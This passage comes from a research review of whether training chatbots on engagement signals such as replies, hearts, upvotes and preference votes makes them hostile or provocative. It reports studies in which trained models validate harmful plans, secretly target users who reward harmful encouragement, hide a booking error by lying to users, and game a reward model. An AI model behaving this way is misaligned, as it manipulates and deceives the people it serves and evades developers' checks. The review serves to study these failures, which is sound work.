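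Epstein and colleagues suspect that many replies are confrontations. That fits research by Daniel Mochon and Janet Schwartz, summarised in Tulane University's *Rage clicks*, which found that people were more likely to interact with political content they disagreed with, often out of outrage. But Epstein and colleagues leave a causal test to later work, and replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement they recorded. Their correlations also don't measure provocation, because a post can clash with a reader's values while being polite.

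The distinction between likes and replies suggests that, for chatbots, "the user sent another message" is a riskier label than a heart or a thumbs-up. Reddit votes, which supply some of the public preference data, are also closer to likes than to replies. An upvote can still reward an insult that the voter enjoyed, but the voter probably didn't cast it to object.

### From a public feed to a private chat

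The problem with motives also applies to chatbots, and may be worse there. People can scroll past a post they dislike, but a user who gets a confusing or insulting answer from a chatbot may have to write again to get what they came for. If one reply helps a user settle a quarrel with a colleague, the user may then stop writing, and a label based on further messages will count that reply as a failure. Training on engagement could therefore discourage de-escalation even if users never enjoyed being provoked.

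It is much less certain that provocation keeps people talking to a chatbot. On social media, readers can answer a hostile post to defend their side in front of an audience, or watch other people fight in the comments, but they can do neither in a private chat. A user who came for help with a tax form and got an insult would have little reason to stay. Hostility towards someone else seems the more likely danger, since the readers in the Twitter audit were content to keep seeing attacks on their opponents.

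Humour, usefulness and warmth also draw responses, and a reward model trained on engagement could learn to favour those qualities instead. Facebook users, for example, pressed "love" far more than "angry". For engagement to reward provocation, provocative replies have to get more responses than the funny or friendly replies the chatbot could have sent instead.

A feed algorithm has plenty of hostile posts to choose from because people keep writing them, but an assistant that has been through safety training may write very few insults. That leaves the reward model few examples to learn from and best-of-n selection nothing hostile to pick. Reinforcement learning could still strengthen milder provocations that the assistant does write, such as a needling question or a dig at the user's colleague. Testing this requires dialogue data from a chatbot trained on engagement and a count of how often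 its replies turn hostile. Researchers have run an experiment of this kind with BlenderBot, an early chatbot from Meta.

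## What happened when dialogue systems were trained on engagement

Meta put BlenderBot online in 2022 and later released its conversations with the public. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues used 3.1 million of the chatbot's replies to find out what it would learn from users' behaviour. The argument about provocation assumes that a reward model learns whatever predicts engagement, and that optimising a chatbot against such a model makes provocative replies more common. Their experiment is an early and fairly direct test of both assumptions.

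They trained a separate classifier for each engagement signal, such as whether the user replied at all, or whether the next message expressed joy and had at least five words. BlenderBot then generated 20 candidate replies at a given point in a conversation, and the classifier picked the one it scored highest. OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled the chosen replies for several traits, including whether they contained anything controversial and whether they were unfriendly or confrontational towards the user. Its labels matched the researchers' own more than 90% of the time.

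Crowdworkers also compared each chosen reply with the ordinary BlenderBot's reply. The last column below shows how often they preferred the chosen reply minus how often they preferred the ordinary one, in percentage points.

| How the reply was chosen | Controversial | Unfriendly | Asks for information | Raters' preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BlenderBot | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% | – |
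| Most probable of 20, no engagement signal | 16.0% | 7.0% | 43.0% | +3.0 |
| User replied | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% | −1.0 |
| Next message has 20 words or more | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% | +12.0 |
| Next message has 5 words or more | 19.0% | 9.5% | 56.0% | +5.0 |
| Positive or neutral next message, 5 words or more | 13.0% | 6.0% | 60.0% | +8.5 |
| Positive next message, 5 words or more | 9.5% | 6.0% | 41.0% | +6.5 |
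| Joyful next message, 5 words or more | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% | +9.5 |

Selecting for "the user replied" gave the largest number of controversial replies of any method, while selecting for joy halved that number. Pang and colleagues suggest that the first classifier may have favoured replies that provoke the user into answering one more time, but this is a guess. Asking a question can also get an answer, and the table shows that selecting for a user reply raised the share of replies that asked for information by 15 points. Much of that rise may come from choosing among 20 candidates, though, because picking the most probable one raised the share by 10.5 points with no engagement signal.

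Raters saw no improvement in the replies that the "user replied" classifier chose. They did prefer replies chosen for long answers or for joy. When the researchers excluded replies that were off-topic, controversial, unfriendly or insincere, the lead rose from 12 to about 16 points for long answers and from 9.5 to about 17 for joy. Raters evidently weren't choosing these replies because they were provocative. But their instructions described a good reply as "sensible, engaging, and friendly", so they had been asked to mark hostility down.

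### How firm the BlenderBot figures are

Each percentage for a trait comes from 200 replies, so when controversial replies rose from 17% to 24.5%, they rose from 34 replies to 49. Unfriendly replies rose from 18 to 25. If we treat the two sets of replies as independent samples, the uncertainty is as follows.

| Comparison | Difference in controversial replies | Difference in unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|
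| "User replied" against ordinary BlenderBot | +7.5 points (95% interval −0.4 to +15.4) | +3.5 points (−2.6 to +9.6) |
| Joy against ordinary BlenderBot | −8.5 points (−15.0 to −2.0) | −3.0 points (−8.2 to +2.2) |
| "User replied" against joy | +16.0 points (+8.9 to +23.1) | +6.5 points (+0.9 to +12.1) |

Chance could explain either rise over the ordinary BlenderBot, but it is much less likely to explain the gap between the two signals. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of signal affects how provocative a chatbot becomes, and weaker evidence that rewarding replies made BlenderBot more provocative than it already was.

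It may be fairer to compare the "user replied" classifier with choosing the most probable of 20 candidates, since both methods pick from a batch. The gap in controversial replies is then 8.5 points, with an interval from 0.7 to 16.3. But picking the most probable wording could itself favour cautious replies, which would widen the gap. These intervals also don't account for the number of signals and traits in the study, and with that many comparisons, a few differences will seem meaningful by chance.

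The raters' result for "user replied" is even less certain. It was −1, with a margin of error of about 16 points either way, because it comes from only 100 comparisons. Pang and colleagues collected a second hundred only for signals that had done well enough in the first, which tends to overstate the results of signals that initially did well by chance.

These labels are also imperfect measures of whether a reply is inflammatory. A controversial reply may just raise a serious subject, and the researchers warn that suppressing such replies could prevent people from discussing social injustice. "Unfriendly" is closer, but it covers only hostility towards the user. If BlenderBot had learned to insult a colleague the user was complaining about, neither label would have reliably identified the insult.

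Nobody sent the selected replies to users either, so the results show only which replies the classifier predicted people would answer. Its predictions were right 68% of the time on a test set in which half the cases had received an answer, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the classifier was trained on real behaviour, its tendency to favour controversial replies is some evidence that people did answer them more, but the experiment didn't test this.

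### Why a small advantage is enough

Even a modest bias toward provocative replies in a classifier can change what users see. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's candidate replies are provocative. The classifier's scores follow a bell curve for both provocative and other replies, but provocative replies score half a standard deviation higher on average. If the chatbot sent a candidate at random, one reply in ten would be provocative.

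With best-of-20 selection, an average batch contains two provocative candidates and 18 others. One of the 18 usually wins because there are so many of them. But the winning score tends to lie about two standard deviations above the ordinary average, and scores that high are more common among provocative replies:

e^(0.5 × 2 − 0.5²/2) = e^0.875 ≈ 2.4

A provocative reply is about 2.4 times as likely as an ordinary one to score at that level. This raises the odds that the winner is provocative from 1:9 to about 2.4:9, so the chatbot sends a provocative reply about 21% of the time. With best-of-4 selection, the share would be about 15%. If the gap were a full standard deviation, a chatbot using best-of-20 selection would send a provocative reply more than a third of the time.

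On the same assumptions, a gap of a quarter of a standard deviation would raise BlenderBot's share of controversial replies from 17% to 24.5%. A developer who looked at a handful of scored replies could easily miss a bias that small. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines the same step for flattery, holding the reward fixed while increasing the pressure to maximise it.

### Keeping people talking and bringing them back

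Chai's developers did send the selected replies to real users. Irvine and colleagues assigned separate groups of new users to chatbots with different reward models, or with none, and followed them for 30 days. The changes below are relative to the chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
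| The user doesn't regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The label in the first row prolonged conversations the most but improved retention the least. If longer conversations simply meant happier users, it should also have had the best retention. Something in the replies kept people writing without giving them as much reason to return. Provocation could explain this, but so could a cliffhanger, a pointless question or a misunderstanding that the user had to correct.

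Irvine and colleagues measured length, regeneration and retention but not tone, so their results can't show which of these it was. Provocation would also mean something different on Chai than in a work assistant, because a user who talks to a fictional villain may want some menace.

The experiments with star ratings suggest that engagement can rise without provocative replies. About 84% of ratings were four stars, the maximum. A reward model that predicted whether a reply would get at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9.8%, while one that predicted four stars lengthened them by only 1.2%, within the margin of error. Avoiding bad replies seems to have increased engagement more than seeking the replies people liked most.

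Reddit data shows a similar split between kinds of engagement. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, trained separate models to predict a comment's number of direct replies, the length of the discussion below it, and its net upvotes (upvotes minus downvotes). Comments with many direct replies also tended to start long discussions, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean identical rankings). The correlation between direct replies and net upvotes was only 0.35, so a model trained on upvotes predicted replies poorly.

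The features that predicted success were mostly harmless. When the models scored replies to "I love NLP!" (natural language processing), "Me too!" got the lowest score on every measure. The reply predicted to start the longest discussion invited an explanation of how the technology works, and the one predicted to get the most upvotes pointed to a textbook. Among simple word patterns, questions were associated with longer discussions and "lol" with fewer responses.

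Gao and colleagues also filtered their data in ways that would have removed some provocation. They compared only comments written within an hour of each other under the same post or comment, and they never used a comment with more downvotes than upvotes as the preferred one. A comment that drew many angry replies was therefore excluded as a preferred example if it was mostly downvoted, but an insult that the community upvoted could still be used as one. The researchers did not test for hostility, so it's unclear how much of it their models learned to favour.

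### Training on upvotes

In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) used Reddit votes for reinforcement learning rather than just ranking. They counted a comment as successful if its score was at least 40% of the score of the comment it answered, and trained a reward model on about 360,000 comments. They then used it to train six small open models, once with prompts from ordinary chatbot conversations and once with prompts from Reddit. The table shows each model's toxicity score on a standard set of prompts before training (lower is better) and how much it changed afterwards.

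| Model | Before training | Change with ordinary chat prompts | Change with Reddit prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-1B | 0.058 | −0.017 | +0.012 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.068 | −0.030 | +0.010 |
| LLaMA-8B | 0.069 | +0.001 | +0.024 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.095 | −0.034 | −0.067 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.071 | −0.018 | −0.034 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.078 | −0.039 | −0.021 |

With ordinary prompts, toxicity fell in five of the six models even though the reward came from Reddit votes. This suggests that engagement signals from social media don't always make a chatbot hostile, and it fits the view that upvotes are a safer signal than replies. With Reddit prompts, toxicity rose in three models and fell in three. Scott and Roberts blame the rises on exposure to Reddit's hostile content, but that can't be the whole explanation, since two of the Pythia models ended up less toxic with Reddit prompts than with ordinary ones.

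A second version of the reward model was also given the Reddit community each comment came from and when it was posted. This version predicted votes more accurately, but training Falcon-1B with it raised the language model's toxicity to 0.100, higher than both the original Falcon-1B and the one trained with the first reward model. The extra information probably let the reward model predict votes without learning much about what makes a reply suitable.

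The clearest harm was to accuracy. After training with ordinary prompts, all six models did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. With Reddit prompts, three did worse and three did better, so the paper's summary that factuality fell under every condition is too strong. TruthfulQA doesn't count hedges, so these results don't show whether the models repeated misconceptions hesitantly or confidently.

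All six models were small and started without the safety training commercial assistants receive. The experiment is useful mainly because it shows that the same reward model can have different effects in different settings. A developer who tests an upvote-based reward only on polite requests could miss how it affects replies in an argument.

### A reward for saying goodbye

Han and colleagues used hearts to train Meta's assistant, which changed its replies in a different direction. They tested three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts for each. The version that gave predicted hearts a weight of 0.1 received 9.7% more hearts than the version that ignored them, and the version with a weight of 0.3 received 28% more. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 19%. Users rarely gave hearts, so even the larger gain was only 28 extra hearts per 100,000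 prompts.

Replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but hardly changed in length. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The lower-weight version also tended to say goodbye, with "bye" appearing in 2.0% of its replies. In one example, the high-scoring reply to a user's greeting said that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day.

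BlenderBot, by contrast, asked more questions when the classifier selected for replies. Both signals count as engagement, but selecting for replies favoured keeping the conversation going, while the other signal favoured ending it pleasantly. Neither is necessarily what a user needs. For example, someone angry with a colleague may benefit from being asked what happened, but an assistant that has learned to end conversations warmly might not ask.

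Training on hearts could also make an assistant more willing to help attack someone. Users seldom give a heart to a refusal, so the reward model sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals. Han and colleagues tried removing unsafe examples from the reward model's training data, but this made little difference, and they relied on a separate safety reward to compensate. Training on hearts still lowered the assistant's safety scores. Its helpfulness score fell by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one.

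None of this involved provoking the user. The largest increases in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where people probably welcome warmth. The case shows that an engagement signal can distort an assistant's behaviour while making it nicer to talk to. A developer who checked only for hostility would miss the problem.

### Starting from a well-behaved model

Best-of-n selection only chooses among replies the model has written, so it can't pick a provocative reply if a safety-trained assistant never writes one. Reinforcement learning is less limited because each round of training changes which replies are available in the next.

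Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and another language model decided whether they would give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training then made the approved replies more likely. Some simulated users wanted encouragement to take drugs, steal or be violent, and approved of replies that gave it. Others asked political questions that revealed their own opinions.

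The original model behaved well in nearly all of the scenarios. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging the harmful plans and strongly agreeing with users' political views, however extreme. Training had reinforced the slightly more indulgent replies that the model already gave some of the time. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

The researchers chose in advance what the simulated users would approve of, so the experiment provides no evidence about how often real people reward such replies. It does show that a model can learn to find and exploit users who reward them, even when that means overriding its safety training. Even when only 2% of users in the therapy scenario rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else.

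If real users in the middle of a quarrel reward attacks on their opponent, a chatbot could similarly learn to write such attacks only for those users, and its average hostility across all conversations would hardly change. This extrapolates from simulated users with quite different problems, but the possibility is a reason to test for provocation in heated conversations specifically.

The harmful models often scored about the same as the original on standard benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy. That makes sense if a model has learned to approve of a violent plan in a friendly voice, because the reply needn't contain any rude words. The models learned something closer to validating users than to provoking them, and the nearest real-world case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

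Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, and both worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety examples, at up to 75% of the training data, improved benchmark scores but barely reduced the harmful behaviour. They also used another language model to filter out harmful conversations before training. In one scenario, a booking assistant had learned to hide a system error by claiming that a booking had succeeded. With the filter, it stopped lying about the booking but learned to talk users out of booking instead.

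El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found changes that look more like provocation, although in public messages rather than conversations. They trained two models with about 8 billion parameters to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. For each task, GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who chose between two messages, and the model learned to imitate the winner. The audience's choices were simulated deliberate comparisons, even in the social media task, which is meant to represent engagement.

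After training, one candidate's statement changed from praising a "defender of our Constitution" to attacking "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". The share of election statements marked as populist rose from 26.7% to 30.0% in one model and from 23.0% to up to 25.0% in the other. These changes are small, and if each percentage comes from one statement for each of the 1,024 test candidates, sampling error alone is about four points either way.

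The rate of false claims in social media posts changed more, but in opposite directions in the two models. It rose from 1.7% to 4.8% in one, which is the paper's headline increase of 188.6%, and fell from 7.8% to 5.5% in the other. Human participants preferred the trained model's sales pitches in 56% of comparisons, but El and Zou did not test the election statements or posts with people. The simulated voters may have liked the harsher rhetoric more than real voters would.

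### Evidence from current assistants

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the BlenderBot comparison on a current chatbot, training or selecting its replies on several engagement signals and counting how many become hostile under each. The 2026 work on Reddit votes comes closest in method, but its models are far weaker than the ones people now use.

Nie and colleagues at Meta trained chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, choosing training examples partly by predicting whether users would continue the conversation. They released eight new versions after the public launch in July 2024, and seven increased engagement in week-long tests. The largest gains were an 8.8% rise in how regularly people used the chatbots and a 19.4% rise in how much active users did with them.

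Over the whole project, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, while the share with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%. Engagement grew as the chatbots became more upbeat, which is evidence against the idea that provocation is the only or easiest way to raise it. But the main reward came from annotators' choices, so the trend can't be attributed to the engagement signals alone. The published measures of reply style also include no count of hostile or controversial replies, so a chatbot that cheerfully joined in attacks on a user's colleague could score well on both sentiment and preachiness.

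Version 12 shows what can happen when developers push a reward too far. In tests on user prompts, the reward model scored it higher than its predecessor 71% of the time, the highest figure for any release. Yet people used the chatbots no more regularly, and active users engaged with them 2.9% less. Emoji use also rose sharply. Nie and colleagues concluded that the chatbot had learned to raise its reward-model scores in ways that users didn't like, and they afterwards treated win rates above 65% as a warning. This kind of failure is easy to spot because engagement falls, but if provocative replies raised engagement, they would look like an improvement on the same check.

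Some developers no longer treat a user's next message as a sign of approval. The labelling instructions for *WildReward* (2026), a reward model built from real chatbot conversations, label "Okay, next question" as neutral or unclear by default. To count as positive engagement, a message must build on the reply and show clear interest or approval. Under this rule, an angry response from the user would no longer count in the chatbot's favour, but a delighted response to the chatbot insulting someone else still might.

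## What tone people choose when they compare replies

Asking people to compare replies avoids counting an angry message as approval, but people can still choose an insult because they enjoy it. Their choices vary a great deal between datasets, and most of the evidence comes from six public ones.

| Dataset | Who chose | What they compared |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,394 people from 74 countries | Two to four chatbots' replies to their own messages, many of them on values or controversial subjects |
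| Community Alignment | People asked to start conversations about their values | Four replies that one model wrote to reflect different values |
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic's annotators | Two replies in a conversation, judged for helpfulness or harmlessness |
| MultiPref | Two experts and two non-experts for each pair | Two replies to the same prompt |
| Arena | Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks chatbots | Two chatbots' replies to whatever the visitor asked |
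| Reddit | Forum readers | Two comments under one post, which the dataset's builders paired by upvotes |

Reddit votes are engagement signals, but they make a useful contrast.

### Finding the traits that predict a win

Researchers usually decide in advance which traits to test, so they can miss ones they didn't think of. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) instead learned the traits from the data. They turned each reply in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one embedding from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks each difference into a few recurring components. They used 32 components for each dataset, about four of which were active in a typical pair.

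To find out what each component represented, the researchers showed GPT-5 five pairs in which the component was strong and asked for a short description of the difference between the replies. A smaller model tested each description on 300 other pairs, and the researchers discarded components whose descriptions didn't fit. They then estimated how much each trait changed a reply's chance of winning, holding length constant. They left out prompts with a correct answer, such as maths and coding questions.

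They report each effect as a change in win rate. An effect of +9% means that the reply with more of the trait wins nine percentage points more often than its rival, or about 54.5% of the time against 45.5%. Most of the effects on tone are about this size, so they are weak tendencies, but best-of-n selection can turn a weak tendency into a strong one, as the toy calculation about compliments showed.

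The components predicted choices fairly well on Arena, where their improvement over guessing was 93% as large as a full reward model's. The figure was 77% on PRISM and only 30% on HH-RLHF, so the components miss much of what Anthropic's annotators responded to. The effects are also correlations, so people may choose replies with a certain trait only because it tends to accompany something else they like.

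### Balance, firmness and informality

PRISM participants tended to prefer calm wording. A neutral, formal tone that avoided inflammatory or partisan language had an effect of +9%, while asserting definitive opinions had an effect of −8%. But participants disliked evasion at least as much as definitive opinions. Refusing to express an opinion on a controversial topic lost a reply 14 points, and expressing uncertainty instead of answering lost it 10. People who asked about abortion or religion apparently wanted the chatbot to discuss the subject and present more than one side.

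On HH-RLHF, a neutral tone without profanity gained 14 points. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) trained reward models on the same dataset and also gave them each reply's toxicity score, its length, whether it was a refusal, and how closely it matched the prompt. Together these features improved the predictions, but each had only a weak effect by itself. Annotators' dislike of rude replies therefore seems to depend on what else the reply does.

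Reddit readers, by contrast, rewarded definitive answers (+8 points), slang or informal language (+7) and jokes in place of detailed guidance (+3). A curt, dismissive quip with no practical advice lost 3 points, so favouring these traits did not mean favouring rudeness. The readers were voting on other people's comments, and a joke that suits a forum thread may not suit a private conversation with a chatbot.

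Each dataset had its own components, so Movva and colleagues ran a second test to compare the datasets directly. They chose some general traits and had a language model judge which reply showed more of each in 10,000 random pairs from every dataset. Flippant jokes made a reply more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Arena, and less likely on HH-RLHF. Arena voters strongly favoured an informal tone, which PRISM participants marked down more than any other trait. A developer who pools these datasets is training one reward model on conflicting preferences about tone.

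The evidence on assertiveness looks contradictory even within PRISM. Findeis and colleagues found that, in pairs where their judge model detected a difference, the reply with more confident statements won about 61% of the time on PRISM, 62% on Arena and 65% on MultiPref. But Movva and colleagues found that replies with definitive opinions did worse on PRISM.

The two measures probably capture different things. "Penicillin was discovered in 1928" is a confident statement that few people would want a chatbot to hedge, while "Abortion is wrong" is a definitive opinion on a question that divides people. Findeis and colleagues also didn't hold length constant, and confident replies in their Arena data tended to be longer. When people deliberately compare replies, they do seem to favour confidence in general, which helps explain how reward models come to mark down hedges, but they don't necessarily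 favour a chatbot that takes sides.

### Lower ratings but more first places

PRISM also shows that a trait can lower a reply's average rating and still make the reply more likely to be rated highest. Participants rated every reply on a 100-point slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the conversation continued with the chatbot they had rated highest. Kyrychenko and colleagues used Perspective's toxicity scores to predict both the rating and which reply was rated highest.

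For the top place they used a logistic regression, in which a coefficient β describes how the odds change as toxicity rises from 0 to 1. For a rise of 0.1, the calculation is:

change in odds = e^(0.1 × β) − 1

Across all conversations, the coefficient for toxicity (β) was 0.729, so a 0.1 rise in toxicity was associated with about 7.6% higher odds of ranking first. The paper reports 10.73% because it calculates the effect of a full one-point rise and divides by ten. This overstates the effect of a 0.1 rise, since the odds multiply with each step rather than rising by a fixed amount.

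The effect came mainly from conversations in which participants had chosen to discuss a controversial subject. There β was 0.914, which gives 9.6% higher odds of coming top (the printed figure is 14.94%), with a 95% interval from about 3% to 17%. In the other kinds of conversation, toxicity had no clear effect on which reply came top. Even a 9.6% increase in odds is small, and would raise a 25% chance of coming top to about 27%.

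Ratings moved in the opposite direction. A rise of 0.1 in toxicity went with a score about 6.4% lower across all conversations (the paper prints 4.83%). Both results can be true if toxic replies divide opinion. Suppose three polite replies always score 60, 55 and 50, while a toxic one scores 80 with 40% of people and 10 with the rest. The toxic reply has the lowest average of the four, at 38, but 40% of people rate it highest.

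A developer might then build preference pairs by setting each person's top reply against the other three. The toxic reply would never lose to the replies that score 55 and 50, because neither ever comes top. A reward model trained on these pairs would rank the toxic reply second of the four. Six people in ten hated it, but the developer would need to keep the ratings to see this.

This explanation fits the numbers but isn't the only one. The regression didn't control for whether a reply was a refusal, and refusals on controversial subjects are likely to be both polite and unpopular. Some replies that Perspective scored as toxic may also just have discussed an ugly subject in plain words.

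Toxicity was far from the best way to come top. A 0.1 rise in the combined score for reasoning and nuance was associated with about 11% higher odds of coming top and a 13% higher rating. Compassion raised ratings by only about 2%.

Ratings of toxic replies also varied between participants. Those who wrote more toxic messages rated these replies higher than others did, and people under 45 rated them lower than older people did. Toxic messages were also the strongest predictor of toxic replies, although compassionate replies were also more common after them. Someone who writes toxic messages is therefore more likely than others to receive a toxic reply and to rate it favourably. Training a chatbot on that person's ratings alone could make it more toxic with each round.

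### Cheerful, polite and offensive replies on Arena

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, an April 2025 study by Arena researchers Chen, Chiang and colleagues, used a Gemini model to sort replies into five emotional tones, from "very positive" (extremely enthusiastic or cheerful) to "very negative" (angry, sarcastic or strongly dismissive). The middle category, "neutral", covered calm and factual replies. The table shows how often each tone beat three of the others.

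| Tone of the reply | Against neutral | Against negative | Against very positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 64% | 78% | – |
| Positive | 59% | 71% | 45% |
| Negative | 36% | – | 22% |
| Very negative | 54% | 65% | 43% |

Cheerful replies won most often, and mildly dismissive ones did badly. Surprisingly, very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that many of these negative replies answered requests such as "Roast me", and so gave users what they asked for. If so, these wins don't show a preference for inflammatory replies.

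The 54% win rate for very negative replies may also be partly chance. The exact published figure requires at least 563 votes, 304 of them for the very negative replies. If that is the real count, the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 58%. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for length, formatting and emojis, a very negative tone had almost no effect, while a mildly negative tone still made a reply less likely to win. Length had several times more effect than any tone.

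None of this shows that Arena voters reward de-escalation. A "very positive" reply could calm an angry user, but it could also flatter them or cheerfully endorse a bad plan. Better chatbots may also be more cheerful, in which case voters could be responding to the quality of the answers rather than their tone.

Cheerfulness and politeness also differ in how much they help a reply win. In the Arena votes from June to August 2024 that Findeis and colleagues analysed, the more enthusiastic reply won about 59% of the time, but the more polite one won only about 51%. The more polite reply won much more often in two other datasets, taking 63% of the pairs in PRISM and 71% in MultiPref. The study's overall strength measure, which also accounts for how often a trait comes up, was 0.15 for politeness in PRISM, 0.14 in MultiPref and 0.01 in Arena.

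The datasets differ even more on offensiveness. The more offensive reply won about 29% of the time in PRISM and 15% in MultiPref, but 87% in Arena. The Arena result is the most direct evidence that people sometimes deliberately choose offensive replies. But it comes from only 70 of the 10,000 Arena pairs, and the less offensive reply may not have answered the question at all.

### When the alternative is a refusal

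Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) came across the problem in *EvalTree* while looking for weaknesses in well-known chatbots. They grouped Arena's prompts by the ability each one tested and ranked 64 chatbots within each group. In a group about communicating ethically on sensitive subjects, weak models such as Alpaca 13B ranked far above GPT-4. About a fifth of the prompts in that group were toxic, compared with 5% across Arena.

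They then used OpenAI's moderation tool to find pairs in which one reply was toxic and the other wasn't. Voters chose the toxic reply in 50.89% of these pairs and the non-toxic reply in 28%, and the other 21% were ties. Excluding ties, voters chose the toxic reply about 64% of the time.

In the sensitive group, the toxic reply won 86.84% of the time, the non-toxic reply won 2.63%, and the rest were ties. These percentages match 33 wins, one loss and four ties, so the result may rest on as few as 38 votes.

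These votes are hard to read as approval of toxicity because the non-toxic reply was often a refusal. Movva and colleagues print four Arena pairs in which the difference between refusing and complying was especially clear. All four users wanted fiction, most of it sexual or about bodily functions. One asked for an interview with the only survivor of a plane crash, who had apparently eaten the other passengers. One chatbot wrote the interview, and the other said it didn't feel comfortable doing so. A vote for the first was a vote for getting the story, which doesn't show whether the voter would like a chatbot to insult a colleague.

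Arena voters clearly disliked refusals. Movva and colleagues found that refusing had an effect of −31%, the largest of any trait in their Arena analysis, which means the refusing reply won about 34% of the time. Findeis and colleagues found that it won only about 12% of the pairs in which their judge saw a difference. The results probably differ because the two methods counted different things as refusals. The component that Movva and colleagues labelled "refuses user's request" was active in 16% of pairs, but only 8.8% contained an explicit refusal, so it must also have picked up milder reluctance.

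By the stronger figure, a refusing reply wins 12% of the time, so the reply that answers wins about 88%, almost the same as the 87% for offensive replies. Refusals could therefore account for the whole effect if most of the 70 offensive replies were compared with a refusal, but Findeis and colleagues don't report how many were.

But refusals don't explain everything. Arena voters also marked down replies that avoided sexual or intimate descriptions, by 14 points. The effect remained when Movva and colleagues adjusted for refusals and when they removed every pair containing an explicit refusal. Some voters evidently wanted the sexual content and weren't just choosing the only answer on offer. The same could be true of insults. A fair test would use only pairs in which both chatbots answered but just one reply was hostile.

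PRISM suggests that people can dislike refusals without liking offensive replies. The refusing reply won about 33% of the time and the more offensive one about 29%, so participants tended not to favour either. In MultiPref, refusals won slightly more often than they lost, which would be unlikely if people simply preferred any answer to none.

### What happened when researchers reversed the votes

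Movva and colleagues trained a small reward model, based on Llama-3.2-3B, on the Arena votes and tested it on RewardBench 2, which checks whether a reward model gives the best reply the highest score. The model had learned to prefer unsafe replies and was right on 8.9% of the safety questions, while guessing would have scored 25%.

They then swapped the labels on up to 1,000 of the pairs in which one chatbot had most clearly refused and the other had complied, so that the refusal counted as the winner. The new reward model got 46.2% of the safety questions right, an improvement of 37 percentage points (written as "+37%" in the paper). Scores on other abilities, including maths and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error.

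A fairly small number of votes had therefore caused much of the problem, and a developer could fix it without discarding the rest of the data. But the repaired model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. The test also measured whether the reward model scored refusals above harmful replies, not whether it scored calm answers above hostile ones. Scoring refusals higher could even make things worse for a furious user who needs help writing a difficult message.

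The same votes influence Arena's public chatbot rankings, which use Elo scores, a chess rating system in which the gap between two scores predicts who will win. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the scores with the 1,000 labels reversed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 16 of the 30 chatbots moved by at least 50 points. Newer, higher-ranked chatbots tended to lose points, which suggests that they refused less often. If so, refusals should distort newer votes less.

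### Different people or different conversations?

Arena may attract people who like rudeness and PRISM may have attracted people who don't, but the datasets also differ in what people asked and which replies they could choose from. MultiPref allows a partial test of whether the kind of rater matters, because different kinds of rater judged the same 10,000 pairs of replies. Findeis and colleagues found that experts, non-experts and the language model GPT-4 Turbo favoured much the same traits. The largest difference in strength between any two of these groups was 0.08, for how much they rewarded longer replies, while differences between datasets reached 0.20.

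This suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the conversations rather than the raters. The evidence isn't conclusive, because people differ in more than expertise and MultiPref's raters weren't Arena's visitors. The PRISM results on age and toxic messages show that the choice of raters makes some difference.

People can show a preference for civility only if the replies differ in civility, so the way developers produce the replies matters as well. PRISM took replies from 21 chatbots, which differed in tone and in whether they would discuss a subject at all. Community Alignment had one model write four replies with different values, so the replies differed more in what they recommended than in tone. An optimistic framing that left out criticism gained 12 points there, and a focus on emotions and empathy lost 5. The trait closest to de-escalation, recommending open communication over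 strict boundaries or keeping one's distance, gained only 2.

PRISM, MultiPref and Arena offer limited evidence about provocation. In each dataset, the judge model used by Findeis and colleagues found a difference in offensiveness in at most about 2% of pairs, and a difference in how far the replies reinforced the user's anger in at most about 1%. Such data give a reward model very few examples of furious users. Its score for a reply that insults a furious user's opponent therefore depends largely on patterns learned from other conversations, where confident answers usually won and the value of jokes, slang and politeness varied by dataset.

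The table below puts the main results on a single scale, the percentage of pairs won by the reply with more of the trait minus the percentage won by the other reply. Zero means the trait made no difference. Numbers marked † come from Movva and colleagues, who held length constant, and the others come from Findeis and colleagues, who didn't. A dash means neither study gives a comparable figure.

| Trait | PRISM | HH-RLHF | MultiPref | Reddit | Arena |
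|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording, without inflammatory language or profanity | +9† | +14† | – | – | – |
| More polite | +26 | – | +41 | – | +1 |
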